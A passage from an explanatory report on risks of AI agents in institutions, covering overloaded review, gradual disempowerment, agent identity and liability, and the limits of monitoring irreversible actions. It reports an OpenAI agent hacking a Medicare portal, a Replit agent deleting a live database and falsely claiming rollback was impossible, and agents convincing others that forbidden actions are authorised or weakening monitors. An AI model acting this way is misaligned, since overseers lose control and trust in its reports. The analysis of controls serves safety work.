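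The plan was to keep the flaws secret until everyone could update, but the first attempted attacks came on 17 October, before the release, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. According to Constantin (2026) in *A structural failure*, the flaws' identification numbers began to circulate online at about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, and the Foundation moved the release from 22 to 21 October. Five hours later, Constantin reports, Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack, and copies spread before it could delete the original. Barnes adds that the software supplier Chainguard released repaired versions more than six hours early. Such a release is risky because, as Volker Dusch of the Foundation told Barnes, people can now turn a repair into an attack much faster than before.

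Once the PHP fix was public, operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP and how to tell if the update had worked, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Censys' *PHP2Shell* reports that government agencies across Europe took websites offline as a precaution. Cran's *PHP2Shell CVE-2026-109618 CVE-2026-109619* (2026) found that about three in four PHP services that disclose their version ran 8.1 or older, and Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* confirms that those versions received no official fix. The share that stayed exposed was probably lower, because the PHP team helped others adapt the fix for older versions.

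Arghire described mass activity soon after the release, while SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no mass attacks. Both reports can be true if most of the activity was scans and failed attempts. Whittaker's *PHP had a rough week for security* (2026) reported no initial wave of mass break-ins as of 30 October. Whittaker credits the coordinated release, but also the luck that the flaws were hard to exploit.

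According to Arghire's *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (2026), the PHP2Shell repair also left one flaw partly open, which PHP fixed on 19 November along with six other critical flaws. In December, Irei asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the security industry had overreacted. The lack of mass attacks does not settle that question, because the warnings and shutdowns may have helped prevent them.

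The same small team was already overloaded. Daubois (2026) says in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that AI has made reports much easier to write and that the team has a backlog. Between 1 July and 14 October, the team published 15 vulnerabilities and closed 106 reports that were duplicates, could not be reproduced or did not describe a vulnerability. Ruling out a false report can take as long as confirming a real one. The overload left the team with less time for an emergency, but it does not explain the delay that began in 2024, before the recent surge in reports.

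### A company that doubled its output

Submissions can increase without making results worse. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI, and output per developer doubled. Total proposed code changes rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

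The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. The company later sent many changes through AI review and automatic approval. Yet the share of changes that developers reversed fell slightly.

This is good evidence that an institution can take in a large amount of AI-written work without an obvious loss of quality. But people reverse only the mistakes they notice, and even at a constant error rate, more changes mean more mistakes. If 2% of changes need reversing, 1,000 changes produce 20 reversals and 3,100 produce 62.

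Unlike most institutions, software developers can also use automated tests to catch many faults within minutes, and they can usually restore the previous version. A court has no automated test for a wrong judgment. The company kept up by letting work bypass its human reviewers, which would be much harder to justify for asylum claims.

### How an institution loses the ability to check

Each step towards displacement can look reasonable. Suppose a benefits office decides 10,000 claims a month with 50 assessors, who each handle 200. It introduces an AI system, and for a year the assessors agree with nearly all its decisions. The office therefore keeps only five assessors, who check a tenth of the claims.

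Six months later someone discovers a fault that may have affected every decision since the cuts. The five assessors would need five years to reassess all 60,000 claims, even if they did nothing else. The original 50 could have done it in six months. The office also cannot switch the system off, because its staff can handle only 1,000 of the 10,000 new claims that arrive each month.

Something similar happened in Australia without advanced AI. From 2015 the government used an automated scheme, later nicknamed Robodebt, to look for overpaid benefits. It spread people's annual income evenly across the year, which produced false debts for people with irregular earnings. Staff had previously checked apparent overpayments, but the scheme left recipients to disprove the debts, sometimes with years-old payslips. In 2021 a federal court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7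 billion from about 433,000 people.

There are early signs that human review is declining in AI development itself. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations. Human reviewers checked about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI, and typically 8.1 percentage points fewer of those that did. This gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so it may reflect who uses AI rather than how reviewers treat AI-generated code. Among "fleet operators", who appear to run many coding agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

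### Discrimination and false information in official decisions

A biased AI system affects everyone it assesses, while a biased official affects only the people whose cases that official handles. Those people may also get a different decision from another official on appeal. An appeal offers little protection against a system's bias if the appeals office uses the same system.

Official data can also make a bias look correct. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but past records show 60% of recorded crime in the first. A police force with 100 officers uses an AI system that allocates patrols according to these records, so 60 officers go to the first district and 40 to the second. If each officer records one offence a day, the new records again show 60% in the first district. The system's forecast appears accurate, and the new records never correct the original error. Darius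 and colleagues describe a similar feedback loop in their welfare scenario.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority selected claims for checking using a risk model that treated the lack of Dutch nationality as a warning sign. Officials wrongly demanded repayment from tens of thousands of parents, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Harsh rules and officials' own conduct caused much of the damage, so a fairer model alone would not have prevented it.

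Better models may not remove the problem either. Hacker and colleagues describe evidence that some training methods reduce explicit bias, but also that implicit bias appeared to increase with model size in two model families. They argue that biased decisions also have an economic cost, because employers miss suitable workers and borrowers who would repay cannot get credit.

False information can enter decisions even when a person signs them. If an AI tool adds an invented fact to 1% of case summaries, an office that handles 10,000 cases a month will produce 100 false summaries each month. An official who reads only the summary cannot catch the error.

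### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues extended this concern from single institutions to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Their argument can be set out in five premises:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
2. AI could replace people in almost all of these roles.
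3. Competition pushes organisations to make the replacement, even if they see the long-term danger.
4. Institutions that need people less will respond to them less, even if formal rights such as voting remain.
5. Each system affects the others. Companies that no longer need workers can lobby governments that no longer need their taxes, so people cannot rely on one system to correct another.

If all five hold, people could permanently lose control of their future even if no AI system seizes power and each one does exactly what its owner asks.

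Critics can point out that people often keep influence without doing productive work. Pensioners, for example, do well in many democracies. Defenders can answer that pensioners still vote in societies that depend on their children's work, and that no state has yet been able to function with almost no human labour. Oil-rich states are the closest comparison. Many need little tax from their citizens and give them little say, which supports the first and fourth premises. But Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and has kept them, so the loss of influence is not inevitable.

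Another objection is that people would have their own capable AI advisers, which could warn them and help them organise. This objection is serious because people facing earlier political changes had no such help. But a warning does not remove the incentive to compete, just as it would not for companies that share a fishing lake.

Governments can change that incentive with rules that bind all competitors, as they do when they require banks to hold capital. Countries find it harder to agree on such rules with each other, particularly if each fears that the others will use AI to gain a military advantage.

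The third premise has the best support so far, at least on a small scale. The company that He and colleagues studied reduced human review to keep pace. The fourth has the least, since nobody has shown that using AI makes a government listen less to its citizens. The argument is therefore better as a reason to preserve people's ability to take decisions back from AI than as a forecast.

### Fees and limits

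A fee can partly offset the ease of filing claims with AI, but it deters people according to their wealth as well as the quality of their claims. In 2013 Britain introduced fees of up to £1,200 for taking an employer to a tribunal, with reductions for people on low incomes. Claims fell by about two thirds and stayed low. The success rate also fell, when it should have risen if the fees had mainly deterred weak claims. The Supreme Court struck the fees down in 2017 because they prevented access to justice.

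A refundable deposit is fairer, although a poor applicant may still be unable to pay it upfront. A limit on submissions avoids this problem. The US National Institutes of Health, for example, now accepts at most six grant applications a year from each lead researcher, after one submitted more than 40 in a single round. The same rule would be harsher in recruitment, because people who are often rejected need to apply for more jobs.

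Institutions can also ask for evidence that is easy for a serious applicant to provide. Daubois asks people who report PHP flaws to reproduce the problem themselves and include the smallest program that triggers it. This filters out raw AI output without a fee, but it may exclude a beginner who has found a real flaw.

### AI-assisted triage

AI can sort submissions so that staff see the most important ones first. PHP's security team uses it to group reports with the same cause and to test whether an attack works, while a person makes every final decision.

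Letting the AI reject submissions is riskier. Suppose the office with capacity for 100 cases receives 120 a day, of which 80 are genuine and 40 worthless. A filter that removes 90% of the worthless cases and 5% of the genuine ones leaves 80, and the average time falls to 24 minutes. But it also rejects four genuine cases a day, or about 1,000 in a working year. If the filter flags unusual wording as spam, many of those may come from people writing in a second language. Staff should read a random sample of the rejected cases.

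### Appeals and retained staff

Appeal rights let people get a wrong decision corrected, but they help only those who use them. Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 claims a month, 500 of them wrongly. If one in five of those 500 people appeals successfully, 400 still go without their money. People who appeal are likely to have more time, confidence or legal help than those who do not.

AI could make appeals easier for everyone, which would shift the overload to the appeals body. If an agency made 10,000 decisions a month, half were appealed, and the body could hear 1,000 appeals a month, its backlog would grow by 4,000 a month. The agency can reduce the number of appeals by reopening similar cases itself once one appeal exposes a common error.

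Keeping trained staff protects against displacement more directly. If the benefits office had kept 15 assessors instead of five, they could have reassessed the 60,000 claims in 20 months, starting with the people in greatest need. The extra salaries come from a budget that might otherwise pay for benefits or shorter waits. The assessors also need to decide some claims without seeing the AI's answer, partly to maintain their skills and partly because approving an answer without comment is weak evidence that anyone has checked it.

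### Applying the manageability tests

| Test | Overload | Biased or false decisions | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone see it? | Yes, by tracking arrivals and spare capacity | Only by comparing groups and checking original files | Hard to see, because each step looks reasonable |
| Can someone act? | The institution, within its budget and legal duties | The institution, its supplier and the courts | Each institution in part, but competition discourages it |
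| Does the control act in time? | Yes, if it starts before capacity runs out | Often not, because decisions take effect before an appeal | Only while trained staff remain |
| Can the damage be undone? | Mostly, except where delay itself causes harm | Partly, through repayment and new decisions | Increasingly difficult, and perhaps impossible for a whole society |
| Has the control been shown to work? | Fees and limits reduce volume, but can exclude valid claims | Courts have ended unlawful schemes, often years late | No direct evidence at the scale of a society |

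Overload is the easiest of the three to manage, provided managers watch spare capacity as well as waiting times. In the queue example, an office that waited to act until the average time reached a full day could take on fewer than one extra case a day, on average, before the backlog grew without limit. An alarm at 80 or 90 arrivals a day would leave time to hire staff or limit submissions.

An institution can test for displacement with a drill. For one week, staff in one department would decide every case without AI, while managers measured how many they completed and how often they made mistakes. If the department failed, the institution would know that it could no longer switch its AI off safely, and it could start rebuilding its staff before a fault forced a shutdown.

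## Tracing failures across organisations: identity, records, liability and insurance

An organisation can correct a bad decision only after someone finds out how it came about. Its own logs may be enough if it runs all the agents involved, but when several organisations run them, each usually holds only part of the record.

### A purchase above the limit

Reid and colleagues describe a company that authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers in an online marketplace. While the agent negotiates with a supplier's agent over several days, a manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it in the company's access system. But the agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. Suppose the price is $18,000 and the supplier has already shipped the servers.

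An investigator would need to know:

- **Which agent acted.** The company may run 20 copies of the same purchasing agent, so the identifier has to single out one running copy.
- **For whom it acted.** The identifier should lead to a named person who answers for the agent. That link is lost if several agents share an account, or if one agent serves several departments and nobody records which of them gave it the task.
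- **With what authority.** The investigator needs the limit at the moment of purchase as well as the limit at the start. The difference between them reveals the fault.
- **What each side recorded.** The supplier's log shows an offer and an acceptance, but only the buyer's system shows the lower limit.

The supplier has little reason to trust the buyer's log, because a buyer that regretted the deal could alter it. Each company can therefore digitally sign its records as it creates them. If the companies also keep a shared log that reveals later changes, neither can secretly rewrite its account. A company can still sign a false entry. The terms are harder to dispute afterwards if both agents have to confirm them in a fixed form before the deal closes.

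Good records would show how this purchase happened but would not have prevented it. Preventing it would have required the agent to recheck its limit before committing, or the marketplace to allow a cooling-off period.

### Three ways tracing fails

The simplest problem is missing or fragmented records. The supplier may have deleted its log after 30 days, or the two companies may have used different reference numbers for the same deal. Shared identifiers and an agreed storage period would solve this.

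Even with complete records, investigators may not know which step caused the failure. Suppose the supplier's agent had also sent an ambiguous message about the "authorised amount". The cause could be that message, how the buyer's agent interpreted it or the outdated limit. Investigators could replay the negotiation, changing one step at a time. They would need to run each version many times because agents do not behave identically in every run. If the purchase went through in 90 of 100 replays with the old limit and in three of 100 with the new one, the limit would be the main cause. The supplier would have to make its agent available for the test.

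In the third case, which Reid and colleagues call diffuse causation, many individually reasonable actions together cause harm, and no single step is decisive. For example, 100 companies overload the public map server by each sending it 20,000 requests a day. If any one company stopped, the server would still receive 1.98 million requests a day, nearly twice its capacity. Reid and colleagues conclude that such harm can be attributed only to the participants together. Better logs would show how much each company contributed but would not identify a culprit.

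### Testing and monitoring agents together

A company that tested its agent alone would see 20,000 harmless requests. If all 100 companies tested their agents together on a copy of the server, they would discover the overload before it affected anyone. Several projects are developing shared test environments, but there is no accepted method yet. Without one, a company can test its agent with imitations of other companies' agents, but the reliability of the results depends on how accurately it has guessed what those agents are like.

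Population-level monitoring looks for the same kind of pattern after deployment. A marketplace can monitor the agents on its platform this way if its terms require sellers to share data. Companies may resist giving sensitive information to a body that also serves their rivals, but monitoring doesn't always require it. In a 2025 trial run by the payments network Swift, 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data.

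### Standards in use and in development

Companies can already give their own agents separate identities. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points to two existing standards. SPIFFE gives each running program its own identity, and OAuth 2.0 lets a user grant a program limited access without sharing a password.

Many people give agents their own passwords, so the agent's actions and theirs look the same in a log. Permanent access keys are a poor substitute because they work for anyone who obtains them. Evidence of human approval can also be weak. NIST warns that people who receive too many requests start clicking "allow" by reflex, and the log then records approvals that nobody considered.

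Other standards are less advanced. Transaction Tokens are meant to carry information about the original authority from agent to agent and help narrow that authority at each handoff. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops alternatives to passwords, is working on credentials that tie a consumer's agent to its user, but NIST says this work is at an early stage. OpenID Foundation (2026), whose members maintain widely used login standards, told NIST that people and agents expect finer control than today's identity systems can reliably provide.

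NIST's own project has moved slowly. It published a concept paper on agent identity in February 2026 and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) in October. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the summary of a talk scheduled for 10 November, reports that the concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses and describes the practical demonstration as still to come. The US government also lacks a unified system across its own agencies for establishing an agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

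Payments are further ahead. Mastercard launched Agent Pay in Australia in January 2026, and some customers of two large banks can now authorise an agent to buy things for them. Reid and colleagues report that the shop, its bank and the cardholder's bank can each see that an agent made the purchase.

| Tool | State of the standards | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity for a company's own agents | Established | Each company |
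| Identity for consumers' agents | Early, except in payments | Card networks, for their own payments |
| Identity on the open internet | Formats exist, but no widely trusted issuer | Voluntary participants |
| Signed and joined logs | Signatures are established, but joining logs requires an agreement | Business partners or a shared platform |
| Joint testing | No accepted method | Early shared projects |
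| Population-level monitoring | No common standard | Platforms, for their own users |

### Agents that nobody vouches for

The open internet has no trusted organisation that issues identities to agents. Reid and colleagues compare the problem with website security, where the non-profit Let's Encrypt made certificates free and automatic, and nearly every site now has one. A commercial platform can identify its own agents but has no incentive to identify anyone else's, and an agent run on a home computer may have no issuer at all. McConvey (2026) reports in *Agents are going rogue* that several identity organisations, including GLEIF, which oversees a global system of company identifiers, are working on ways to verify agents.

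An issuer would also need a way to cancel an identity, but no central list of cancelled identities reaches everyone who might check one. Current decentralised systems therefore make credentials expire quickly, which is awkward for agents that run for months.

An account on Moltbook, the social network for agents, can reveal little about its owner. Security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners for its more than 1.5 million agents, or one for every 88 agents. An owner with 88 agents could use 87 of them to praise the other, and a stranger's agent might mistake this for a good reputation. Security specialists call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack. If each account were tied to a verified owner, a reputation system could count all 87 reviews as one or ignore them.

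### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it hacked into a Medicare statistics portal run by another agency, Services Australia, and retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline from documents tabled in parliament.

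| Date | Event | Days since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | |
| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the breach internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 29 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and national cyber officials have been informed | 9 |

OpenAI found the breach during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed a report of a "security vulnerability" to an address for public tip-offs, where staff noticed it about a day and a half later. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records or personal information. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth,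 2026) reports that the incident may also have compromised three other government systems.

A deadline for notifying victims, counted from discovery, could have saved about a month. It would not have shortened the 54 days before that, when OpenAI may not have known what its agent had done, or the nine days the news took to travel through the government. Faster detection would have helped most, and an agreed emergency contact would have been easy to arrange.

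Agent identifiers would probably not have helped Services Australia, because the agent got in through a flaw in a public interface, without an account or password. The agency learned of the breach from the agent's owner, which had kept records and eventually searched them. An owner without records might never have discovered the breach.

This case became public, so other organisations can learn from it, but most failures stay private. Reid and colleagues note that the main incident databases collect only harms that are already public. Companies worried about their reputations keep quiet about failures they catch internally, although disclosing them could warn others before anyone is hurt.

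### Who pays when many agents contribute

Tracing can show what happened without settling who should pay. A United Nations model law on automated contracting, which countries can choose to adopt, offers a possible answer for the server purchase. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of the law's main rule, under which a company is responsible for the deals its system makes unless the other side knew, or should have realised, that the system was acting in an unintended way. The supplier could not see the lower limit, so the buyer would probably owe the $18,000. This seems fair, since the buyer could most easily have prevented the mistake.

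Responsibility is harder to assign when the fault lies in the model. The developer may know the model's weaknesses without knowing how customers will use it, and customers don't know the weaknesses. Reed and colleagues suggest that the company using the AI should remain primarily responsible, with suppliers sharing responsibility according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. Dividing responsibility this way would give developers a reason to disclose known problems, but it would also require evidence from several companies, which could cost more than a small claim is worth.

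Liability is also hard to assign when many companies each contribute a little to the same harm. Suppose the overloaded map server causes a loss of £1 million. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's action, and each of the 100 companies can truthfully say that it would have.

Some legal systems relax this test. Under joint liability, the victim can recover the full amount from any one of the companies, which then has to pursue the others. This protects the victim, but a company that sent 1% of the requests might have to pay for everything. Under proportional liability, each company pays only its share. In 1980, California's Supreme Court allowed people harmed by the drug DES to claim from manufacturers according to market share, because they could not identify which company had made the pills their mothers took. In the server case, each company would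 owe £10,000, which may be less than the cost of suing it.

Both approaches normally require the defendants to have done something wrong, but sending 20,000 requests may have been reasonable. A small charge on every request could instead pay for a compensation fund. Victims would not have to sue 100 companies, but someone would need enough control over the server to collect the charge.

### Why insurers fear correlated claims

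Suppose an insurer covers 500 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of a £1 million claim caused by AI. It can expect five claims a year, costing £5 million. If the claims are independent, there will be more than 12 in only about one year in 500, so £7 million a year in premiums and a modest reserve would be enough. Now suppose all 500 companies use the same model, and one fault in it triggers every claim. The expected cost is still £5 million a year, but once every 100 years on average the insurer must pay £500 million, or 71 years of premiums.

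Insurers often cannot tell which situation they are in, because applicants may not know which models their own suppliers use. Some have responded by excluding AI. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude generative AI from general liability cover. The wording comes from Verisk, which drafts policy forms for much of the industry. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability, which applies to almost any use of AI.

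Other insurers sell specialised cover for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies through Lloyd's of London that pay when an AI system performs worse than expected. Such insurers can also demand better records, an influence that insurers give up if they exclude AI altogether. For example, AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents developed by a company that also arranges insurance for them, requires a log of the full chain of agents' actions, according to Reid and colleagues.

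Specialised policies do not remove the correlation. An insurer can protect itself by capping what it pays for any one event, but with a cap of £50 million, each of the 500 companies would receive £100,000 towards a loss of £1 million. Governments have sometimes covered losses that private insurers would not, as Britain did when it backed a terrorism insurance pool in 1993. A similar scheme for AI could weaken companies' incentive to avoid relying on the same model, unless it charged more to companies that shared one.

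### Privacy and universal agent identity

Tying every agent to a verified owner would make failures easier to trace, but it would also make it easier to monitor people. If someone's agent used a single permanent identifier to look up symptoms, contact a debt adviser and book a train, anyone who combined the records could reconstruct that person's day. Whistleblowers and political dissidents would be at particular risk. People without official documents might be unable to use an agent, and whoever issued the identities could cut a person off by cancelling theirs.

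South Korea's experience with identity checks supports these objections. From 2007 the country required large websites to verify the identity of people who posted comments. In 2011 hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users from one internet company. The Constitutional Court struck the rule down the next year, partly because it saw no clear evidence that illegal posts had fallen.

Supporters of agent identity can reply that verification need not reveal a name. Cryptographic methods can give each person one identifier per service, with no visible link between those identifiers. Moltbook could then see that 88 agents had the same owner but could not match that owner to a clinic's patient. An agent can also prove, for example, that its owner has enough money for a purchase without disclosing the account balance. The issuer of the identifiers could keep a record linking them to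 the owner's real name and release it only under a court order.

These methods would prevent much casual tracking, but the issuer's list would still exist, and hackers could steal it or a later government could widen access to it. Car number plates, for example, began as a way to find the owner after an accident, but automatic cameras now use them to record the movements of millions of vehicles. Separate identifiers also make tracing harder, because a monitor could not see that one owner was behind suspicious activity on ten platforms.

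A reasonable compromise is to require a verified owner only when an agent signs contracts, moves money or changes official records, and to let agents read public pages anonymously. This would cover the server purchase and most disputes over payment. It would not have covered the agent that breached the Medicare portal, because that agent started on a page open to everyone.

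## Irreversible harm and the limits of monitoring

Suppose a hospital's AI agent pays a £5,000 invoice twice. A clerk notices the next day, and the supplier returns the second payment. Now suppose the agent posts 5,000 patients' records on a public website, where strangers copy them within minutes. The clerk again notices the next day and takes the page down, but the strangers still have their copies. The same next-day check removes nearly all the harm from the duplicate payment but very little of the harm from the leak.

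A control that operates after an agent has acted can only repair the damage or prevent more of it. If the harm is complete and irreversible as soon as the agent acts, the control can do neither. Nagaraj and Lee develop this point into a theorem about large groups of agents and conclude that "nothing substitutes for prevention". This conclusion is narrower than it sounds, because their definition of prevention includes some controls that many people would call monitoring.

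### The floor that later detection cannot lower

Like the earlier result on shared models, the theorem concerns a common shock, but it covers only irreversible harm. It uses these quantities:

- θ is the harm an agent causes by taking the irreversible action.
- φ₀ is the chance that an agent takes it in normal conditions.
- φ is the chance that an exposed agent takes it when the shock occurs.
- g is the share of agents exposed to the shock, for example because they run on the affected model.
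- c is the strength of prevention, from 0 for none to 1 if the shock no longer makes the action more likely.
- p is the probability of the shock.
- 1 − τ is the share of worst cases that expected shortfall covers.

As the number of agents grows, the expected shortfall of the average harm per agent tends to

θφ₀ + θg(φ − φ₀)(1 − c) × p / (1 − τ)

The first term is the harm that occurs even without a shock, and the second is the extra harm from the shock.

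Suppose θ is 1,000, φ₀ is zero, φ is 10%, half the agents are exposed and there is no prevention. A shock then causes an average harm of 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 50 per agent. If the shock has a 1% probability and expected shortfall covers the worst 2.5% of cases, p / (1 − τ) is 0.4 and the floor is 50 × 0.4 = 20.

| Change | Floor |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Halve the exposed share, to g = 0.25 | 10 |
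| Raise prevention to c = 0.5 | 10 |
| Do both | 5 |
| Improve detection after the action | 20 |
| Add more agents, half of them exposed | 20 |

Messages between agents can raise the floor if an exposed agent can convince others that a forbidden action is authorised, which makes them exposed too. With a branching ratio of 0.5, the exposed share grows from 50% to about 64% and the floor rises from 20 to 25. With a ratio of 2, the share reaches at least 80% in a large group, however few agents were exposed at first, and the floor is at least 32. Limiting which agents can message each other is therefore another way to lower the floor.

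A similar calculation can rule out a design before anyone builds it. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's illustrative examples, an agent makes an irreversible transfer of at least $50,000 in about 0.6% of customer sessions. The average loss over the worst 1% of sessions is at least about $30,000, even with perfect detection afterwards. If the company can tolerate only $2,500, it must prevent the agent from making such transfers.

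### Monitoring while agents are running

A second result concerns monitors that watch agents continuously. Nagaraj and Lee assume that the irreversible action takes no time and happens at random, at a rate Λ that depends only on what the agents are able to do. The chance of at least one such action in a period T is

1 − e^(−ΛT)

An irreversible action with a 1% chance of happening each month has about an 11% chance of happening within a year. Adding monitors or checking more often doesn't change this, because monitors detect the action only after it has happened. Removing the relevant permission from half the agents halves the monthly rate and lowers the yearly chance to about 6%.

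Monitoring works much better when harm takes time to develop. In another of the paper's examples, a trading agent starts building a position that will exceed its borrowing limit in 20 seconds. Each check gives only weak evidence, so the monitor needs about 35 checks before it can raise the alarm. At ten checks a second, that takes about 3.5 seconds, which leaves time to stop the agent. At one check every 30 seconds, it takes more than 17 minutes.

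Monitoring can also fail, or the agents it watches can weaken it.

### Whether detection redirects attackers

Nagaraj and Lee also argue that spending on detection can increase irreversible harm. In their model, an attacker divides a fixed amount of effort between a route that monitoring can detect and a hidden route that leads to irreversible harm. As detection improves, the share of effort that goes to the hidden route rises from 14% to 99.8%, and the harm through that route rises from 0.15 to 0.40 in the model's units.

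But by the same formulas, total harm falls from about 1.08 to 0.40, because the visible route becomes almost useless to the attacker. In this example, detection makes things worse overall only if a unit of irreversible harm is more than about 3.7 times as bad as a unit of other harm. The attacker in the model also never gives up, although some real attackers would probably stop once most of their attacks failed.

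### What the argument assumes

Detection cannot lower the floor in the theorem because the theorem assumes that detection comes too late to stop the action. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that the result weakens if reviewers can block the action before it takes effect. In the example, reviewers who block 90% of harmful actions would lower the floor from 20 to 2, as prevention of c = 0.9 would.

Such review still lets some harmful actions through. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's simulations, reviewers block 90% of the harmful actions they check, but they cannot check everything. At a million customer sessions a year, about 660 irreversible events would still occur.

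Nagaraj and Lee also count confirmation steps and settlement delays as prevention, so whether a control is preventive depends on when it takes effect. A program that checks an agent's outgoing emails prevents leaks if it holds each email until the check is complete, but only detects them if it reads copies afterwards. An organisation that took the conclusion to mean that monitoring is useless might wrongly remove a check that holds emails.

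The February 2016 theft from Bangladesh's central bank, which predates AI agents, shows how much this difference matters. Thieves used the bank's access to the Swift payment network to order 35 transfers, worth nearly $1 billion, from its account in New York. Banks stopped 30 of them before payment and recovered another, worth $20 million, after a misspelt name raised suspicion. The other four, worth $81 million, reached the Philippines, where much of the money disappeared through casinos.

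The theorem also treats irreversible harm as a single event, but many leaks continue for some time. If an agent publishes the records of 1,000 patients a minute from a hospital with 100,000 patients, and a monitor stops it after ten minutes, 10,000 patients have permanently lost their privacy but the other 90,000 have not. Detection can also prevent the next incident if someone responds by removing a permission. The second result excludes this benefit because it assumes that monitoring never changes the rate of incidents.

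As with shared models, the floor depends heavily on the probability of a shock. Nobody has calibrated the formula to a real deployment, and using it requires putting a single number on harms such as the exposure of someone's medical history. The formula is more useful for identifying which controls can work against harm that is complete as soon as it occurs than for deciding how much to spend on them.

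### Why firms spend too little on prevention

Suppose a payments company could spend £1 million a year on controls that would reduce its own expected losses by £600,000 and those of connected firms by £900,000. The controls are worth £500,000 more than they cost, but the company would be £400,000 worse off if it paid for them alone.

Nagaraj and Lee prove a general version of this for firms whose failures can spread to each other. Each firm accounts for the harm that comes back to it through the network but ignores the harm that stays with others. The shortfall in prevention is therefore largest at the firms that can affect the most others, directly or indirectly. In an illustrative network of 200 firms, requiring each to adopt the level of prevention that is best for the whole group reduces expected harm by 39%.

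In the model, each firm's best choice doesn't depend on what the others do, so persuading firms to coordinate would achieve nothing. Nagaraj and Lee recommend either setting a compulsory minimum, higher for better-connected firms, or cutting the connections through which failures spread.

The claim about coordination is less certain than the rest because it follows from how the model adds up risks. In practice, a firm may see little point in protecting itself while attackers can still reach it through careless partners. If those partners improved their security, the firm's own spending would be more worthwhile. Liability could also narrow the gap where victims can trace the harm and afford to sue.

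### Making actions easier to undo

Whether an action is irreversible depends partly on the system's design. *Revisable by Design* (2026) classes an action as irreversible if nothing can compensate for it, or if compensating for it would cost too much. By this definition, deleting a database is irreversible only if there is no backup. In July 2025 a coding agent on the Replit platform deleted a company's live database and then wrongly reported that a rollback was impossible. The user tried one anyway and recovered the data.

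*Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes by how someone could recover from them. By default, its software requires approval before actions in the three classes that are hardest to undo, which lets reviewers focus on the actions where a check beforehand matters most. But the software does not make backups itself, so an action labeled recoverable may not be if the operator has not set up backups. *POLAR* (2026) proposes showing the recovery steps to the person who approves the action, who could then notice a missing step.

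Few systems can undo much at present. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, found that rollback was the rarest capability it examined, and that rollback of effects outside the system, such as payments, was rarer still. An operator who discovers that an agent relied on false information also needs a record of which later actions depended on that information, and most of the surveyed systems do not keep one.

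Four measures can make harm reversible or prevent it, though each has a cost. The figures in these examples are invented.

**Delays.** A company that makes 1,000 payments of £10,000 a day could hold each one for 24 hours and cancel any that turn out to be wrong. This would keep £10 million from its suppliers at any time, which would cost them £500,000 a year at 5% interest. Holding only the 2% of payments that go to new recipients would cut this cost to £10,000 a year, but would miss a duplicate payment to an existing supplier. A delay helps only if someone finds the problem before the payment goes out. OpenAI took up to 54 days to document its agent's breach of the Medicare portal, far longer than most businesses could hold a payment.

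Escrow lets a third party hold a buyer's money until both sides confirm the deal. In the earlier case of the agent that bought servers above its new limit, escrow might have let the company recover its $18,000 if it had noticed the purchase before the supplier shipped the servers. The supplier would have waited longer for its money, and someone would have had to pay the escrow fee and settle any dispute. Escrow doesn't work for information that the recipient has already read.

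*Parallax* (2026) describes a system that saves a copy of a file or database before an agent overwrites or deletes it. The copies take up storage and create more places from which someone could steal the data. The agent must not be able to delete them. Backups cannot recall an email or reverse a request to another company's system, so *Parallax* recommends human approval for irreversible actions like these. Reid and colleagues note that the software running an agent can include such approval checkpoints.

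A shop could narrow its agent's permissions so that it can issue refunds of up to £200 but must send larger ones to staff. If 50 of its 1,000 daily refunds are above £200 and each takes ten minutes to check, the checks would occupy about one full-time employee. The agent could still issue many small refunds by mistake, so the shop would also need a daily limit on the total.

### Which harms monitoring cannot undo

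Most harms from connected AI systems can be repaired, such as a wrongly refused loan, a false fraud flag or an unpaid benefit. The table lists harms that may be permanent and separates those that happen at once from those that build up gradually.

| Mechanism | Complete once the action takes effect | Builds up before it becomes permanent |
|---|---|---|
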